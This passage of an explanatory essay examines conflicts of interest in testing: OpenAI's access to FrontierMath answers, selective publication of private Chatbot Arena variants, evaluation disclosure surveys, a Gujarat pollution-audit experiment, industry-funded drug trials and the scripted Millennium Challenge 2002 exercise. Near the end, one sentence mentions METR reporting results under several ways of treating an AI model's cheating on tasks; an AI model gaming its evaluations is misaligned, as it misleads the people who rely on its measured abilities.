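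The arrangement drew wide attention in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential. The contractor wrote that most of them believed only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

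Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study most of the answers to a test that would compare its models with its competitors' models.

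Epoch AI also needed permission to name its funder publicly. It had asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the o3 launch. Even then, it didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them. The contract didn't prevent it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more systematic and open with them.

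Epoch AI's account of the held-out set also changed. In its first reply, preserved in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI described an "unseen-by-OpenAI" set that allowed it to verify results independently. It later said that it was still finalizing the set, and that OpenAI would own those 50 problems too and receive the questions, though not the solutions. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder quoted him as saying that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out set.

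Even a finished set of 50 problems could have revealed only a large distortion. If a model scores about 25% on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and the other 50 are equally hard, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)), or about 6.7 percentage points. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 points, so if access to the solutions had raised a model's score from 15% to 25%, the increase might well have gone unnoticed.

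None of this proves that OpenAI misused its access. It had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and one of its researchers publicly denied that it had used them to guide o3's development. Epoch AI also pointed out in its first reply that developers benefit from an uncontaminated test, since a company that trains on the test problems can no longer use them to measure its progress. But a verbal promise is hard for others to check, and even without training on the problems, a team that can see the answers can tune its prompts and harness until the score rises.

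The problem was the terms of the funding, not the money alone. Work of this quality is expensive, and Epoch AI had approached several possible funders, but it could have accepted the money on terms that left the solutions with Epoch AI and made the funding public from the start. It has since promised to disclose sponsorship and data access before contributors take part. In June 2026 it also published a corrected version of the benchmark, so newer scores are not directly comparable with o3's 25%.

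### What public bodies choose

Government institutes can pick their own tests, but they have priorities too. The UK AI Security Institute starts by considering how large the possible harm is, and it decides for itself how to handle elicitation, including the token cap.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In June 2025, the Secretary of Commerce told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI's work with other governments aims to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

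Developers also help shape the methods. In December 2025, CAISI brought the ten-member network together with industry representatives in San Diego to discuss good practice in automated evaluation. The consensus that followed reflected much of CAISI's existing work, including its draft guidance on benchmarks. Consulting companies makes sense because they know a lot about testing their own models, but it also gives them a say in how public bodies will test those models.

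A newer NIST programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), doesn't let developers see the test data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes the programme, which NIST announced on 27 July 2026. Researchers and other experts can contribute original data with a task, and NIST runs leading models on it. Developers can also submit a model themselves and see how it compares with competitors on the same criteria. If FrontierMath had worked this way, OpenAI could have paid for the problems without getting the solutions.

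AITE is voluntary, however, and developers decide which models to submit. It starts by testing models that process both images and text on tasks in quantum science, genomics and video analysis for public safety, so it doesn't yet test for help with hacking or weapons. The first phase accepts only a few outside models and tasks. According to PYMNTS, NIST cautions that results on so few datasets may not predict how a model performs elsewhere.

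### Why developers want to keep control

The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessments can complement a developer's own but not replace them. Internal teams know their systems and how they built them. Few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and few people combine skill in elicitation with expertise in a field such as biosecurity. The shortage matters because an unskilled outsider could miss a dangerous ability that the developer would have found.

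Security is another reason. A thorough test may require a version of the model with fewer safeguards, and a detailed description of the remaining safeguards could help an attacker. The Forum therefore wants assessors to show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any, and to receive only what they need.

Repeating a full set of tests also takes a lot of staff time and computing power, and OpenAI says it needs automated tests because it releases models more often than before. The Forum would have developers bring in outsiders when this is most likely to produce useful information.

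How much control the developer keeps depends on what the outsider is asked to do. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation, assessors repeat the developer's tests or check its reasoning, so they work largely within its assumptions. In a robustness assessment, they choose their own methods. In supplementation, they contribute expertise or staff to the developer's own evaluation. The Forum accepts that independent methods can reveal risks that internal tests miss. It also suggests repeating tests whose results are surprising or close to a threshold. A different scoring rule or token cap is most likely to change the verdict in those cases.

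The Forum's reasons support letting developers run tests more than they support letting developers decide what the results mean. Knowing how a model was trained helps a team elicit its abilities, but it gives the team no special authority on how much risk the public should accept. An outsider could set a threshold or scoring rule without handling the model, and months before it is ready. Developers also have some control over the shortage of qualified assessors, since the Forum itself says they can help the field grow by giving outsiders appropriate access.

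## Does a conflict of interest change the results?

OpenAI could see most of FrontierMath's answers, but nobody has shown that this raised its score. In AI, it is often fairly easy to show that a developer had an opportunity to tilt a result, but much harder to show how far the result moved. The best-documented AI case involves a leaderboard, where simple arithmetic gives the size of one kind of bias. Researchers in pollution control and medicine have more direct evidence.

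### Picking the best of 27

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into a score for each model that accounts for the strength of its opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 to identify unreleased models competing under aliases.

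"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers tested several private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories tested none.

This practice can raise a score even if every variant is equally good. Votes are a sample, so each measured score is the true score plus some luck. If the luck follows a bell curve, a single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard errors too high. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.977^27, or about 46%. On average, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants scores about 2.0 standard errors above its true level, and this gap grows slowly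 with the number of variants.

| Private variants | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | If the standard error is 11 points | If it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

An 11-point standard error is realistic for a model with few votes. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, without telling the site, and got scores of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. Four other models ranked between the two copies. A 22-point lead means winning only about 53% of the votes against an equally good model, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

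Arena replied that the margins of the two scores overlap, so the difference is noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, since a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. Arena made a better objection to the paper's simulation, pointing out that the size of the gain depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers had chosen. The paper also reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is what the table gives for a standard error of 5.

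Arena also argued that any large gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the gain is real. Suppose their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 11 points and the standard error is also 11. The best-scoring of 27 variants will then score about 31 points above the average variant, and about half of that gap will be due to luck. The part due to luck disappears as new people vote on the released model. If Arena pools old and new votes, that part will have halved once there are as many new votes as old ones. But before the dispute, Arena could announce a score as soon as a model had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing, so the bias was largest at launch, when a high score is most useful for marketing.

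More votes can't correct a score if the model on the leaderboard isn't the one people can use. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025). Votes for that model, however many it won, would not show how good the ordinary Llama 4 was.

Private testing also gives developers more of the questions that Arena's users ask, which they can use for training. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that the result may not apply to the live leaderboard because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions whose answers are judged by a language model. This objection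 is fair, though ArenaHard's questions come from Arena's own users.

Both sides had a stake in this argument. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer contests than its competitors. They disclosed this. Arena, defending its own product, said that any developer could test variants privately, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Neither side published the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so outsiders still can't tell how much Meta gained.

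Arena later changed some of its rules. By September 2025, under its *Leaderboard Policy*, the site, then called LMArena, labelled a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model had received enough new votes after its release. The April 2026 policy keeps this rule, and a developer that launches a model early on Arena must now confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. But developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is finished. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score. Willison had complained that Arena's first response skipped over the selective publication of scores, which he considered the most interesting part of the paper.

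### What developers leave out

Outsiders can sometimes repeat a developer's test on ordinary benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards*, a survey of published results by Reuel and colleagues, includes 180 combinations of model and benchmark with scores from both the developer and an outside evaluator. For these, the developers reported none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outside evaluators reported 16.6% of them.

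When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores agreed to within 5% in about half of cases. The larger gaps in the rest don't prove that developers inflate their scores. Some of the comparisons may be between two outsiders, and a count of disagreements doesn't show whether the developers' scores were too high or too low. Random variation or a different harness could also explain many of the gaps. Agreement doesn't prove that scores are accurate either, since two honest evaluators using the same broken tasks will get similar wrong scores.

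Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on AI agent benchmarks and 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks. The low safety figure offers limited reassurance, because the survey covers public results, and the tests that matter most under a safety framework are often private ones that only the developer can run.

Readers also need to know who chose the evaluator and on what terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations, on nine kinds of information, each on a scale of 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for what the paper calls integrity, which includes how the evaluators were selected, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they had.

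Only three of the 20 reports, all from developers, said anything about selection, conflicts or contracts, and those mostly described the people hired for human baselines. The reports from METR, UK AISI and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, scored zero on this measure. Staufer and colleagues measured what the reports disclosed, not how good the evaluations were, so a zero doesn't mean that an evaluator gave in to pressure, but readers can't rule that out. Only 7 of the 20 reports described the access, computing power or time available to the evaluators. Without that information, a finding of "no dangerous capability" could simply mean that the evaluators had little time and a model that refused to answer.

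To measure the effect of a conflict of interest, researchers need to compare tests of the same thing by people with and without a stake in the result. The comparison is more reliable if the researchers randomly assign people to these conditions. Four economists did this with factories in India.

### When the polluter picks the auditor

Since 1996, factories in the state of Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its audit firm. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollutants, and sends the results to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors for false reports, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

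In practice, the incentives to please the client and save money were stronger. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors presumably reported readings they had not taken.

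The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, 240 plants kept the normal system. For the other 233, four things changed over two years:

- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor's fee came from a central fund. It was fixed at 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
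- Engineering colleges that never audited this type of plant re-checked a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically within about ten days of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others earned 40,000 or 35,000.

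Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants in the normal system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

Auditors in the normal system reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that only 41% did. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the re-checked readings fell in that range. The re-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Auditors who only wanted to protect dirty plants would have had no reason to overstate the pollution of clean ones, so some were probably saving money by writing down a number under the limit instead of measuring.

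The next table covers all the pollutants, with shares calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| System | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | about 85% | about 56% | 29 points |
| Changed | about 67% | about 62% | 5 points |

The changes eliminated about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some firms worked in both systems at the same time. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new terms, which gave the plant no say in whether the firm got the job or how much it earned. The firms were more honest under those terms, so the improvement wasn't due to better auditors joining the new system.

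Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, as measured in a survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the normal system, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues say this is because the regulator tended to reserve its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which gave the worst polluters the strongest reason to clean up.

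The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the second group got all of them. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, so the pay probably helped, although the researchers hadn't randomized its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work, and without random assignment, an auditor subject to re-checks would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Copying only one change might therefore achieve much less than copying all four.

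### Trials that companies pay for

Gujarat's auditors made up numbers, but a sponsor can influence results without anyone inventing data. Companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs and medical devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published through Cochrane, examined research comparing these trials with trials that had other sponsors. It covers 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

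Company-sponsored studies reported favourable results for the treatment 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), according to a post collected by Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research. If half of the other studies were favourable, about 64% of the company-sponsored ones would be. The conclusions also matched the results less often in company-sponsored studies (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98), though only six papers had examined this.

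Lundh and colleagues found "an industry bias that cannot be explained by standard 'Risk of bias' assessments", which check how well a trial was run, including whether patients were properly randomized and whether doctors knew who was getting the drug. Medical Xpress (2017) reports their list of other ways a sponsor can influence a study: how it frames the question, designs and conducts the study, analyses the data, chooses which results to report and words the conclusions. For example, a company could compare its new drug with too low a dose of an older one. The data would be real and the analysis correct, but the new drug would look better than it should.

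The review compares trials that differ in more than their sponsor. Companies may fund trials mainly when a drug already looks promising, in which case we would expect more favourable results even from honest research. The ratio of 1.27 measures how often results were favourable, not how large the benefits were, so it doesn't mean that companies exaggerate a drug's benefit by 27%. Global Family Doctor's *557 Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 papers examined the size of the benefits, but their findings varied and the reviewers couldn't combine them.

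The review's searches ended in 2015, but newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80% of those that also had other funders. This is only a correlation, and trials with favourable results may attract more citations, which could help explain why both figures are so high.

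### How much of this applies to AI?

The Gujarat experiment is most relevant to outside evaluators of AI. A developer can choose an evaluator, decide what it may see and not invite it back, much as a factory could drop a strict auditor. Outside evaluators therefore face some of the pressures that made Gujarat's auditors report false readings, but the 29-point gap does not measure how strongly those pressures affect AI evaluations. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on AI evaluators.

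Re-checking an AI evaluation would also be harder to interpret than re-checking a chimney's emissions. The smoke contains a certain amount of dust, and two careful teams with the same equipment should find roughly the same amount. A model's score depends on the test's assumptions, so there is no single true score to find. If a second team reran the hypothetical hacking test with the developer's own settings, it would catch a fabricated score but repeat any weakness in the harness. If the team chose a better harness, it might get a higher score, but the developer could reply that the team had tested something else. AI evaluation is more like a drug trial, where a biased design can pass the usual checks.

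Some checks are easier in AI. An evaluator with access to the model and the tasks can rerun a test for a few dollars per attempt. The model's logs also preserve much more detail than a water sample, and another team could score them without knowing what result the developer hoped for.

The drop in pollution is less likely to carry over to AI. Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the study, so an honest report of heavy pollution could be very expensive for a plant. AI developers usually decide for themselves what happens when a model crosses a threshold in a safety framework, and they can change that policy later. More accurate evaluations would therefore give the public better information but might not change what developers do.

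The direction of the bias is less predictable too. A factory always wants low pollution readings, but the result an AI developer wants depends on the test. Opposite biases could cancel out in an average over all AI evaluations, so researchers would have to study marketing benchmarks and danger tests separately. For danger tests, they could start without an experiment by checking whether results cluster just under the limit, the most obvious warning sign in Gujarat. Developers would have to publish their preset limits alongside the scores, for enough models that a cluster was unlikely to be a coincidence.

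## What happened when a military exercise went against its sponsor?

The researchers in Gujarat could measure false reports because engineers re-checked the auditors' readings. Usually nobody does such re-checking when an organisation tests its own idea, but enough documents from one military exercise are public to follow many of the sponsor's decisions day by day. In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the American services to fight together, ran Millennium Challenge 2002 to test a new kind of warfare. Within days, the officer playing the enemy had destroyed much of the American fleet. The command restored the ships, took over the enemy's decisions and finished with an American victory.

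That officer was Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general. He set out his objections in a secret report dated 12 August 2002, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002). The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that seeks the release of government records, says one of its staff requested the report in 2013. The Pentagon released part of it eleven years later, after five agencies reviewed it.

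### A test of quick victory

Millennium Challenge cost about $250 million and ran from 24 July to 15 August. Congress had required both real forces and computer simulations, and the exercise involved 13,500 military personnel at nine live sites and 17 simulation sites. The command's leaders explained the exercise's purpose and early results to reporters in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002).

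The main concept was "rapid decisive operations", the idea that American forces could resolve a conflict in weeks instead of months. It relied on four supporting concepts. A standing headquarters of 55 specialists would save a commander from assembling a staff in a crisis, and a coordination group would bring in civilian agencies. "Operational net assessment" would combine intelligence about the enemy's forces, politics and economy, so that commanders could predict how the enemy would react. In "effects-based operations", commanders would use those predictions to choose among bombing, diplomacy, financial pressure and other measures.

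The scenario was set in 2007. A rogue commander controlled more than half of a Middle Eastern country, and the American side, called Blue, had to secure the shipping lanes and eliminate the enemy's weapons of mass destruction. Micah Zenko, who interviewed most of the senior officers involved, reports in *Millennium Challenge* (2015) that Blue had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, and the enemy, called Red, had 90 under Van Riper. A **control group**, also called the white cell, ran the scenario and decided what each attack had achieved, which is known as **adjudication**. It could also intervene to make sure the exercise tested every concept in the time available. Joint Forces Command sponsored both the concepts and the exercise, and its commander, General William Kernan, could give the control group orders.

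The command's analysis plan defined a successful experiment as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, rapid decisive operations. The definition did not include rejecting the concept or set any result that would count against it as a whole, so even a crushing defeat could lead to a "revision" and count as a success. In practice the command was more open than this wording suggests. Major General Dean Cash, who ran its experiments, told reporters that the aim was to refine or refute the ideas, and the command later held some of them back.

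Van Riper had reason to be suspicious. He had also led the enemy side in Unified Vision 2001, a preparatory exercise the year before. Zenko reports that the control group told him then that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles. Blue's commander had never known where they were, but control had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated effects-based operations. The destroyed missiles couldn't support that claim, because control had assumed the success that the exercise was supposed to test. When Van Riper complained, he got a promise that the next exercise would be free and honest. Just before it began, Kernan said publicly that Red had "the ability to win here".

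### The first attack

Blue started with several advantages. Control let Blue's forces move into the region unopposed during a 17-day jump in the scenario, and rejected Red's plans to lay mines and fire on American ships during that time. Red also had to justify each capability it wanted with detailed evidence, while Blue received weapons that would not exist in 2007, including an airborne laser.

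Future weapons are reasonable in an exercise about future warfare, and Van Riper accepted that this exercise was generally too coarse to show how much they mattered, except in missile defence. The first 50 interceptors of one new type were not due until 2008. Blue fired 67 more interceptors than it could have had even if those 50 had arrived a year early. Van Riper wrote that nobody should draw conclusions from Blue's apparent success in shooting down ballistic missiles.

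Blue then issued an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an invasion to follow, so he struck first. Red fired missiles from the ground, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives headed for the fleet. By Zenko's count, the attack sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper told him it was over in five or ten minutes.

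Control recorded a much smaller loss, ruling that only four ships had been destroyed, none of them major warships or amphibious ships, which carry landing forces. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare had assessed the damage independently. His total is illegible in the released scan of Van Riper's report, but it included ships of both kinds. The surviving parts of the table list several ships as out of action in one column and "fully operational" in control's. According to the report, control had based its numbers on the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue. That may have been a sensible way to keep the exercise going, but it didn't estimate the damage from Red's attack.

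The original losses weren't fully reliable either, because two problems with the simulation made the fleet easier to sink. At the September briefing, Kernan explained that the real ships had to stay in approved training lanes. When they entered the lanes, the software moved the simulated fleet to the same positions, much closer to shore than the Navy would normally fight. Operators had also switched off the simulated ships' defences because the defences kept attacking civilian traffic.

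Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a blog post sceptical of Van Riper, argues that it would have been foolish not to restart the exercise after such a result. It also repeats a naval analyst's claim that Van Riper had made the attacking forces appear out of nowhere. But the blogger found no way to tell which account was true, and noted that the command's 752-page final report doesn't attribute the fleet's loss to the software.

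A software problem kept some of Blue's missiles from intercepting missiles launched from aircraft. The naval expert had corrected for this by removing every air-launched hit, which saved just one cruiser. His correction doesn't show how many other ships would have survived if all their defences had worked, or if they had been farther out at sea.

Operational net assessment was supposed to warn Blue's staff of the attack but didn't, a lesson that doesn't depend on the number of ships. Cash, who could see both sides' plans, knew beforehand that the staff had no idea the attack was coming, although Bell himself suspected it. Van Riper quotes an intelligence summary from 15 July that described Red's flights as practice for a coordinated strike on a valuable American ship, so there may have been a clue. Cash told reporters that the tool had "obviously" failed.

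### Who commanded Red?

Kernan ordered the control group to refloat the fleet. He told Zenko that he had little choice, because real troops were waiting to practise landings in California and elsewhere. Blue used what it had learned to fend off Red's next attacks.

Meanwhile, the rules for fighting at night kept changing. Red was not to start any significant offensive between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because Blue had too few staff to run the exercise around the clock. On 28 July, control issued new rules that stopped Red's ships from moving at night. Early the next morning, control allowed both sides to move, but on land only Blue could start a fight. Zenko writes that neither side could attack at night, which does not match the message reproduced in Van Riper's report. Van Riper thought the confusion had only a minor effect, but he advised against using any of the night-time results to judge the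 concepts.

The larger change came later that day, when the exercise director began sending orders directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. The table lists the main interventions Van Riper reported from then on.

| Date | What the exercise director or control group did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Took over Red's main decisions | Blue had not prepared the way for its landings, and the simulation had to match the real events |
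| 29 July | Refused Red's request to use chemical weapons | It didn't fit the enemy commander's character |
| 1 August | Refused a second request | Blue's response would have required a higher level of secrecy than the exercise allowed |
| 5 August | Told Red to script a surrender on two of four islands | Blue couldn't gather enough force against all four |
| 5–9 August | Scripted the enemy commander's location each day until his planned death | Blue's surveillance had failed to find him |

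The messages to Red's staff were quite explicit about this. One said that an air-defence site near the airborne troops' route was still working and would have to be turned off, and that staff were "aligning numbers on the objectives" to set the balance of forces. Zenko adds that control forbade Red to fire on Blue's transport aircraft and ordered it to place its air defences where Blue could easily destroy them.

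Van Riper complained to Kernan, who replied that a real enemy would never have behaved as he had. Van Riper then told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders and stayed on as an adviser. From then on, Blue's opponent could no longer respond freely. Van Riper also reported that Blue's senior adviser helped set the battlefield conditions, and that on 3 August this adviser took over deciding where Red's chemical weapons were.

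The ban on chemical weapons shows how a practical limit can turn into a claim about the enemy. At the briefing, Kernan justified the ban by saying that the large transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, and that in a real war Blue would have waited for contaminated ground to clear or landed elsewhere. The exercise had no time to wait and few other places to land. That is a good reason to stop Red from using the weapons in the exercise, but it isn't evidence that a real enemy wouldn't use them.

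The other explanation, that chemical weapons didn't suit the enemy commander, is harder to assess. Cash and Van Riper agreed that the sponsoring command's staff had invented the commander, but they disagreed about what he would do. Cash said that some of Van Riper's plans made no sense for the commander. Van Riper replied in his report that the commander was clearly prepared to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director had the final say on how to interpret the character.

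In discussing the surrender on the islands, Van Riper suggested that the exercise might have given Red too many forces, that the simulation might have failed to record Red's losses, or that Blue's intelligence concept might have failed to help Blue concentrate its forces earlier. Only the last would count against the concept. Control's decision to script the surrender made it harder to find out which explanation was right.

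### The command's defence

Kernan had a real scheduling problem. The exercise combined an experiment, which should be free to produce any result, with training for troops who had to be in certain places at certain times. The war in Afghanistan also reduced the time that ships and aircraft were available. The headquarters assigned to command Blue had left for Afghanistan in June, and its replacement had less than two weeks' notice.

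Naval Gazing says it is also not unusual to reset an exercise after an early Red victory, so that participants can learn from the surprise and continue. If Millennium Challenge had ended with the first attack, participants would have learned something about surprise attacks at sea but nothing about the landings or several weeks of joint planning. The post criticises Van Riper for treating the exercise as a contest to win.

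Van Riper had a stake in the result too. According to Zenko, he was a prominent sceptic of the new concepts, worried that the military would soon use them in Iraq, and set out to expose their weaknesses by winning outright. Kernan said he had chosen Van Riper because he was controversial. A hostile opponent is useful in a test like this, but his view of the result needs checking like anyone else's.

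Van Riper's report also had a blind spot, which he partly acknowledged. He called his judgements subjective, and he had no access to Blue's information during the exercise. He saw almost no attempt by Blue to influence Red's population or soldiers, and counted this against effects-based operations. But control staff later told him that Blue had run many such operations and that, for some reason, the material had never reached Red. Some of what he criticised in Blue may therefore have been a fault in how the exercise passed on information.

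These points explain many of the adjustments, but they don't settle whether the outcome was decided in advance. Kernan denied to reporters that the command had preconceived anything. General Peter Pace, the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, said he believed the exercise "was not rigged", the Taipei Times (2002) reported. Van Riper concluded that Blue's victory had been preordained from at least 31 July.

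The command's own final report supports him on the main point. According to a passage Zenko quotes, control eventually limited Red's freedom "to the point where the end state was scripted". The report says this ensured a Blue victory and set up the next part of the exercise, and that the changing rules may have given Blue an advantage. Kernan may have meant only that nobody had planned the outcome before the exercise began. Even so, anyone who heard only the denials would have been misled about how Blue won.

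Zenko and Van Riper agree that the exercise was scripted but explain it differently. Van Riper told Zenko that it was "a sham intended to prove what they wanted to prove". Zenko also describes a command determined to validate its concepts, but he thinks that Congress's demands, misunderstandings about the exercise's purpose and unclear lines of authority made the problems inevitable. His account is a fairer explanation of what went wrong, but it does less to excuse how the command described the result, because the command didn't have to claim more than the exercise had shown.

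### Adjusting an exercise and claiming its result

A sponsor can restart an exercise, restore lost ships or even script a surrender without misleading anyone, as long as it records the first result and claims only what the remaining events can support. It would be wrong to credit the concept being tested with an outcome that the organisers arranged.

At a review on 1 August, Bell discussed a planned special-forces raid at length as a sign that operational net assessment worked, because Blue could strike a few important targets without a large force. But according to Van Riper, the information for the raid had come directly from a special-forces team inside the control group. Staff only later constructed a link to the intelligence database that was supposed to have produced it. In September, Cash told reporters how operational net assessment had persuaded a commander to choose a small strike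 of this kind, apparently the same raid, though he didn't name it.

Other claims were sound because they didn't depend on how Red behaved. The next table separates these from the claims that did, based on what the two generals said at the briefing and what Van Riper reported.

| Possible claim | What happened | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| A commander can direct a force while flying to the battle | He stayed in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders, apart from a gap of about 15 minutes | The communications worked on this occasion |
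| A standing headquarters helps a new staff start quickly | A replacement staff was ready in days, where Kernan said it used to take weeks or months | Promising, but a single case without a comparison |
| Operational net assessment predicts the enemy's actions | Blue's staff missed the first attack | Evidence against the system as it was then |
| Rapid decisive operations defeat a determined enemy | Blue won after control took over Red's decisions | Very little, because Red was no longer free to respond |

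In presenting the command's conclusions, Kernan said only two of the four supporting concepts, the standing headquarters and the civilian coordination group, were ready to go forward. He wanted more work on the other two, effects-based operations and operational net assessment. Zenko writes that officials told the press all 11 major concepts had been validated, but Kernan was much more cautious at the September briefing.

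Despite that caution, Kernan still called effects-based operations a sound concept and predicted that it would become the nation's future way of fighting, although Van Riper had seen little sign of its benefits. The opening summary of U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the exercise the command's "most extensive and realistic assessment" of its concepts to date. The admission about scripting appears elsewhere in the report. *Signal*, the magazine of the professional association AFCEA, reported that the exercise had "tested and validated" new concepts. That sentence did not mention that the command had held back two of the main concepts, or that control had directed the enemy for more than half of the exercise.

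Losing track of an unwelcome first result can be dangerous. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) describes a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which several Japanese carriers were sunk. The umpires cancelled the losses to avoid offending the officers who had planned the operation. American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers in the actual battle. The officers could have taken that possibility more seriously, even though the game hadn't proved it would happen.

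The command could have reported the results of Millennium Challenge in three parts so that readers could judge each one: the losses from the first attack, together with the software faults; the results after the restart, while Van Riper still commanded Red; and the scripted events, presented as training. METR did something similar when it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each of three ways of treating cheating.

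Kernan said he would prefer to test such concepts in simulation, where staff can stop, change something and rerun the event without wasting the troops' time. AI developers already work this way in most capability evaluations. They may be under pressure to meet a release date, but rerunning a test seldom keeps thousands of people waiting, as it can in a live exercise, so they have less excuse for adjusting a test and reporting only the final run.

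## How do military and nuclear testers keep the tested party from controlling the test?

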